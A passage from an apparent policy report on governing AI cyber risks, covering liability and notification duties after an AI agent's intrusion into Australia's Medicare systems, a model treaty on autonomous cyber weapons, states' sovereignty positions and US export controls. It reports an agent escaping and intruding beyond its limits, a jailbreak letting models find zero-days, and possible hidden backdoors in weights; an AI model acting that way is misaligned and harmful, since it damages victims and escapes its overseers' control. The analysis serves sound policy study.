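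That would achieve little in the Medicare case, because the agent apparently saw no personal information. The government could try to recover what it spent on the investigation, but it would probably have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, using records that OpenAI holds. Intent would be a problem in a criminal case. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Such a law would help with future breaches, but a small country might find any judgment hard to enforce if its market matters little to the company.

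A treaty could channel liability to the operator. Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator of a power plant pays for the damage from an accident whether or not it was at fault. Victims do not have to work out whether the designer or a supplier was to blame. The oil-spill convention makes the ship's owner liable in the same way. Both systems generally limit the amount and require insurance. Companies that receive oil by sea also pay into an international fund for damage above the owner's limit.

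Negotiators would have to decide which country's courts hear the claims. Nuclear cases usually go to the country where the accident happened, while oil-spill cases go to the country that suffered the damage. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and harmed a computer in Canberra, the claim would go to an American court under the nuclear rule and an Australian court under the oil rule. Victims would prefer the oil rule. The United States never joined the international oil-spill system and relies on its own 1990 law.

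In the Medicare case, OpenAI both built and ran the model, so it would be the obvious defendant. Where one company runs another's model, a strict operator rule would make the operator liable rather than the developer, even if the fault lay in the model. Under that rule, Australia would not have to prove carelessness, but it would recover money only if the treaty counted the cost of investigating and securing a system as damage. The oil convention offers a precedent, because it covers reasonable measures to prevent or reduce pollution.

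Liability alone also gives companies a financial reason to hide an intrusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion has caused $3 million of damage and that the victim has a 20% chance of discovering it unaided. A company that reports the intrusion pays $3 million, while one that says nothing expects to pay $600,000. For reporting to cost less, the treaty would have to add a penalty of more than $12 million for concealment, since 20% of $15 million is $3 million.

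According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian committee recommended that regulators not be allowed to use the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. This would make reporting safer for companies but could also make it harder to punish a serious failure.

**A treaty could require an AI company's home state to investigate intrusions its systems commit abroad and warn the affected country.** Each government would require its companies to report these intrusions. This would turn a vague expectation of due diligence into specific steps, and make the warnings planned for the US–China channel a general obligation. It would also ensure that the warning reaches the affected country, while the incident registry that scientists have called for might not alert it in time.

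Suppose companies had to tell their own government about an incident within three days of discovering it, and that government then had one day to notify the affected country. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 16 August, 25 days sooner than it did. The notice would also have gone to an official contact point instead of a public mailbox. But the duty to notify would not have covered any of the costs, nor would it have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident. Shortening that period would take better monitoring.

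| Approach | Notice to Australia | Compensation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| National courts | No earlier under the law of June 2026 | Possible, but hard to prove | Evidence and enforcement abroad |
| Operator liability treaty | No earlier without a penalty for concealment | Investigation costs, if the treaty covers them | American participation |
| Home state's duty to notify | About 25 days earlier in the example | None | The United States would need a federal reporting law |

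A duty to notify fits the Medicare case best, because the delay was a bigger problem than the damage. It would also be the easiest of the new duties to agree on, since a government would be promising to pass on information rather than to pay compensation. If an agent shut down a hospital network, compensation would matter much more, so the victims would also need a liability rule.

### A proposal for states that use autonomous cyber weapons

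Nayak and colleagues address a separate gap, states' own use of autonomous systems. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that chooses its own targets and actions within limits set by a state, with no human approving each attack. Their model treaty text would make the state that authorised such a weapon responsible for any harm it causes within those limits. To escape responsibility, the state would have to show both that it had enough control over the weapon when deploying it and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

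They measure control with five scores between 0 and 1, for how well the state understands the system (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A):

Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The pass mark rises with the likelihood that the target is civilian, from 0.875 at 85% to 0.98 for a wholly civilian target such as a hospital. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to American infrastructure for years, scored highest at 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91.

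Nayak and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They assume that somebody has already traced the attack to a state, which is often the hardest part of a real dispute. The weights and pass marks are illustrative, and no court has adopted them. When three separate instances of a language model applied the same scoring guide, they gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, so it is unclear whether any real system could pass.

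The model text may also be weaker than existing law. Under Article 7 of the Commission's articles, a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The proposed wording covers harm within the limits of the authorisation, so a state whose weapon exceeded those limits could argue that the new rule did not apply. This loophole would be serious for systems whose main danger is that they may not stay within their limits.

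The text would not have helped Australia, because no state deployed OpenAI's agent. A treaty that adopted it would still need separate rules for private companies.

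## How sovereignty and national priorities divide the states

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments that resist rules on AI often appeal to sovereignty, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that people have used the word to mean everything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for certain suppliers.

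### Three meanings of sovereignty

The oldest meaning of sovereignty is freedom from outside interference. Inspection interferes most, because foreign officials would enter a country's laboratories and judge them. A rule on responsibility for damage also interferes if a foreign court can judge a government's conduct. In law, a state that accepts inspectors by treaty keeps its sovereignty. An international court held in the 1923 *Wimbledon* case that the right to make treaty commitments is itself an attribute of sovereignty. The objection to inspection is therefore political, and a government can drop it if the treaty offers enough in return.

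Other governments take sovereignty to mean control over information within their country, including which data may leave it and what people may read. This affects how states warn each other of incidents, because a useful warning contains logs and internet addresses that these governments may not allow to leave the country. It also affects the disclosure of security flaws. China, for example, bans sharing unpublished flaws with most foreigners.

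State control over content can complicate a duty to disclose vulnerabilities. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If someone tricks a Chinese chatbot into discussing a banned subject, the model has acted against its operator's intent, which is a security vulnerability under the usual definition. A broad duty to disclose could therefore oblige a foreign researcher to help repair a system of censorship. Drafters could avoid this by limiting the duty to flaws that cause leaks, intrusions or damage. Chinese scholars, conversely, worry that common rules for AI will carry foreign values. One of them, quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), wants shared work on technical risks but no "singular ideological template".

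The third meaning is independence from foreign technology, which a shared security baseline can threaten. Suppose a baseline required hospitals to use one of the most capable AI models to search their software for flaws. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of these models, so a hospital in Brazil could comply only by using a product that another government might withdraw. Inspection raises the same problem if the inspectors need foreign models or equipment. A duty to report incidents would help dependent countries learn about failures in systems they cannot examine themselves.

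### What the main parties want

In July, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the Global Mechanism *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). Its principle of "digital sovereignty" combines freedom from interference with independence in technology. The ministry says each country may choose its own path of AI development and its own AI products, and nobody should force it to take sides. It opposes technological monopolies and "exclusionary arrangements". It wants governments to lead, and objects to companies or "small-circle" groups of states making the rules in their place.

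The paper's most concrete proposal is a global system for testing large AI models and rating their risks, which could become part of a security baseline. But the ministry does not explain who would run the tests or whether foreign testers could enter a Chinese laboratory. The paper also proposes nothing on reporting vulnerabilities, giving notice of incidents or paying for damage.

Ma Shengkun, China's ambassador to Ukraine, describes digital sovereignty as an addition to China's older principle of cyber sovereignty. In *A Voice of Justice in the Digital Intelligent Age* he insists that it means openness and cooperation, not isolation. Other states could also use the principle against China. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that many countries now treat Chinese models as insurance against American pressure, but that Beijing has its own export controls and could restrict future models.

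Russia's call for binding rules mainly targets interference by other governments. Russia also says that technology companies undermine trust in their products by working for foreign armed forces. Kommersant reported that the Russian delegate cited the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 as an example of hidden functions that cause physical harm. A government that fears such functions can examine foreign products before buying them, without a treaty.

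China's delegate made a similar complaint about an unnamed state, clearly the United States. He said it was building AI into its plans for offensive cyber operations, hiring large technology companies to take part, and pressing poorer countries to choose its products. The American delegate replied that the threats come from particular countries, and named Iran.

The United States is the most openly opposed to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme". His administration does accept some duties at home. Its AI task force, which is not a regulator, said in October that developers must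 report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Reporting is probably easier for Washington to accept than an outside audit, because an audit could delay a product's release.

The European Union prefers regulation, but at the UN it wants states to apply the existing norms first. It needs a treaty less than most because its own laws already bind foreign companies that sell there. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

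Many developing states put capacity and access first. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation was on the team that negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that these states wanted to talk about AI as a tool for development, and that some suspected "safety" was a way to keep the technology from them. She said this reminded them of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and expected help with civilian nuclear power in return, and many of them think they got too little help. Dwan also sees growing agreement that states need to discuss safety.

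China is appealing to the same wish for access. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

The table compares these positions with the five parts of a treaty. "D" marks a position documented in a government's statements or laws, and "I" marks an inference from its other positions. The column for developing states describes a tendency, because they are not a bloc.

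| Part of a treaty | China | Russia | United States | European Union | Many developing states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security baseline | D: global standards for testing large models | I: acceptable if it bans hidden functions | D: against global governance of AI | D: has one in its own law | I: welcome if it comes with training and money |
| Duty to disclose vulnerabilities | I: only if the state keeps its early access to reports | D: wants action on hidden functions | I: only if it can keep some flaws secret | D: its law covers exploited flaws | I: welcome, since fixes might reach them sooner |
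| Notice of incidents | D: has agreed to a channel with the United States | D: wants a better directory of contacts | D: has agreed to a channel with China | D: required by its own law | I: welcome, though many lack the staff to send notices |
| Inspection | I: by Chinese bodies only | I: not by Western institutes | I: not by an international body | I: by its own regulators | I: suspicious if it could limit access |
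| Responsibility for damage | I: against foreign courts judging the state | D: wants ways to settle disputes over attacks | D: does not accept due diligence as a general legal duty in cyberspace | D: several members accept due diligence as binding | I: in favour, as likely victims |

Every entry for inspection is inferred, probably because governments have not yet had to respond to a treaty text that includes it. They have said much more about incident notification, where four of the five columns show a documented commitment or request.

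### Who may use American models and chips

Three decisions by the US government in 2026 showed other countries how much they depend on it.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company took the models offline for everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice.

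The government acted for national security reasons. An American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find zero-days and write attack code, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the technology.

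Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow potential jailbreak", and that this did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. That same week it had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so it was objecting to how officials had used such a power. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* also describes an earlier quarrel over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That quarrel makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether security was the government's only motive.

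On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, after a 19-day suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

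The second decision affected Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release. At the start of September, Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A senior US official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the developers were American companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute replied that the risks cross national borders and that no country can tackle them alone.

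It is unclear whether the White House was also behind the refusal to share Mythos 5.1. LBC reported that it was, but the institute's director wrote only that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the restriction, and on 12 October he announced that the institute would keep its early access. When a reporter asked how long this would last, he said anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

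A treaty that relies on national institutes to audit models would have to guarantee their access for as long as the treaty was in force. Britain is a close American ally and has the best-funded institute of this kind, yet in this dispute it briefly lost access because of a request that had no published legal basis.

The third decision was a rule, released by the Commerce Department in November, that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Earlier rules stopped companies from selling the most advanced chips to China but left this option open. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it provides companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced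 Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if it later starts renting them to such customers.

The Commerce Department wants to stop foreign adversaries from using American computing power against the United States. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the department also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks companies there might pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries affected.

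China had already complained in its July position paper that others were deliberately cutting supply chains. The chip rule also fits the paper's complaint about countries that impose their rules on others. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule creates duties for data centre operators outside the United States.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had directed the work. The Treasury secretary also leads the AI dialogue with China. The two governments can evidently negotiate about accidents while they compete over chips, but either side could easily use a new chip rule as a reason to suspend the talks.

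### Who may attend the UN talks

Fifty of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in the Global Mechanism in 2026 were excluded because at least one state objected. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that Russia alone objected to 43, including universities, think tanks and cybersecurity companies. Other states objected to the remaining seven.

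A single state can exclude an organisation by objecting to it. The state need not give a reason, and the organisation has no formal appeal. The Chair has three months to try to change the state's mind. Hakmeh and Kaspar have a personal interest here, since the organisations they work for were among the fifty.

Russia considered some of the applicants politicised and says that organisations should be objective and impartial. China shares part of this view, since its position paper gives governments the leading role, though with "participation of all stakeholders".

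Western governments accused Russia of ignoring the role of the non-state sector. Hakmeh and Kaspar add that many of the excluded organisations run or defend the networks under discussion. They think poorer states will lose most because these states depend more on the experts they meet at the UN, while rich governments can consult their own companies and pay for their own research.

The damage is limited because excluded organisations can still send written comments and hold events nearby, and the thematic groups that meet in December may invite outside experts. But these experts would advise before or after the formal negotiations, and Hakmeh and Kaspar note that comments have less influence once states have settled on a text. The loss is serious for AI because companies and independent researchers find most of the flaws in models. Without them, diplomats could easily draft a reporting duty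 that nobody could carry out.

### Which disputes verification could settle

Only some of these disagreements would disappear if governments could see what the others were doing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, makes a similar distinction. A conflict may arise because states lack information about each other's motives and abilities, or because one of them would gain by breaking its promise. In the second case, information alone is not enough to resolve it.

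The chip rule involves both kinds of problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gains 10 units from a chip sale to Malaysia if the chips stay there and loses 30 if they end up in China. If p is the chance that they are passed on, the sale is worthwhile when

10 × (1 − p) > 30 × p

which means that p must be below 25%. If American officials put the risk at 40%, they will refuse the licence. If inspections or chips that report their location bring the risk down to 10%, they will grant it, and both countries will be better off. This is a problem of trust. For a sale to a Chinese military laboratory, p is already 100%. Inspectors could confirm where the chips were, but the United States would still not want to sell them, because the two countries' interests conflict.

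Disagreement over incident warnings is mostly about trust, since both governments want to avoid a war over an accident. The fear of hidden functions is also about trust, although inspectors may not be able to find a backdoor in a model's weights. By contrast, governments keep zero-days secret because the flaws are useful to them, so better information would not persuade them to stop. Developing states' demand for access is also about interests, and meeting it would take money, training and chips.

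Two of the disputes are harder to classify because the motives are unclear. If Washington restricted Britain's institute because it feared leaks, the institute could show how it protects the models it tests, but better security would make no difference if the reason was that the companies are American. Likewise, if Russia doubts that certain organisations are impartial, they could publish their funding and their members' affiliations, but no disclosure will help if Russia wants governments to negotiate alone. Hakmeh and Kaspar want other states to ask for the reasons behind each objection, and the answers might at least show which explanation is right.

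Verification also cannot show what a government will want in five years. Patell and Guest point out that intentions change as officials come and go, so a government may later break a promise it made sincerely. Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with Washington for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models and keep open-weight models as a backup that they can go on running if a foreign government withdraws access.
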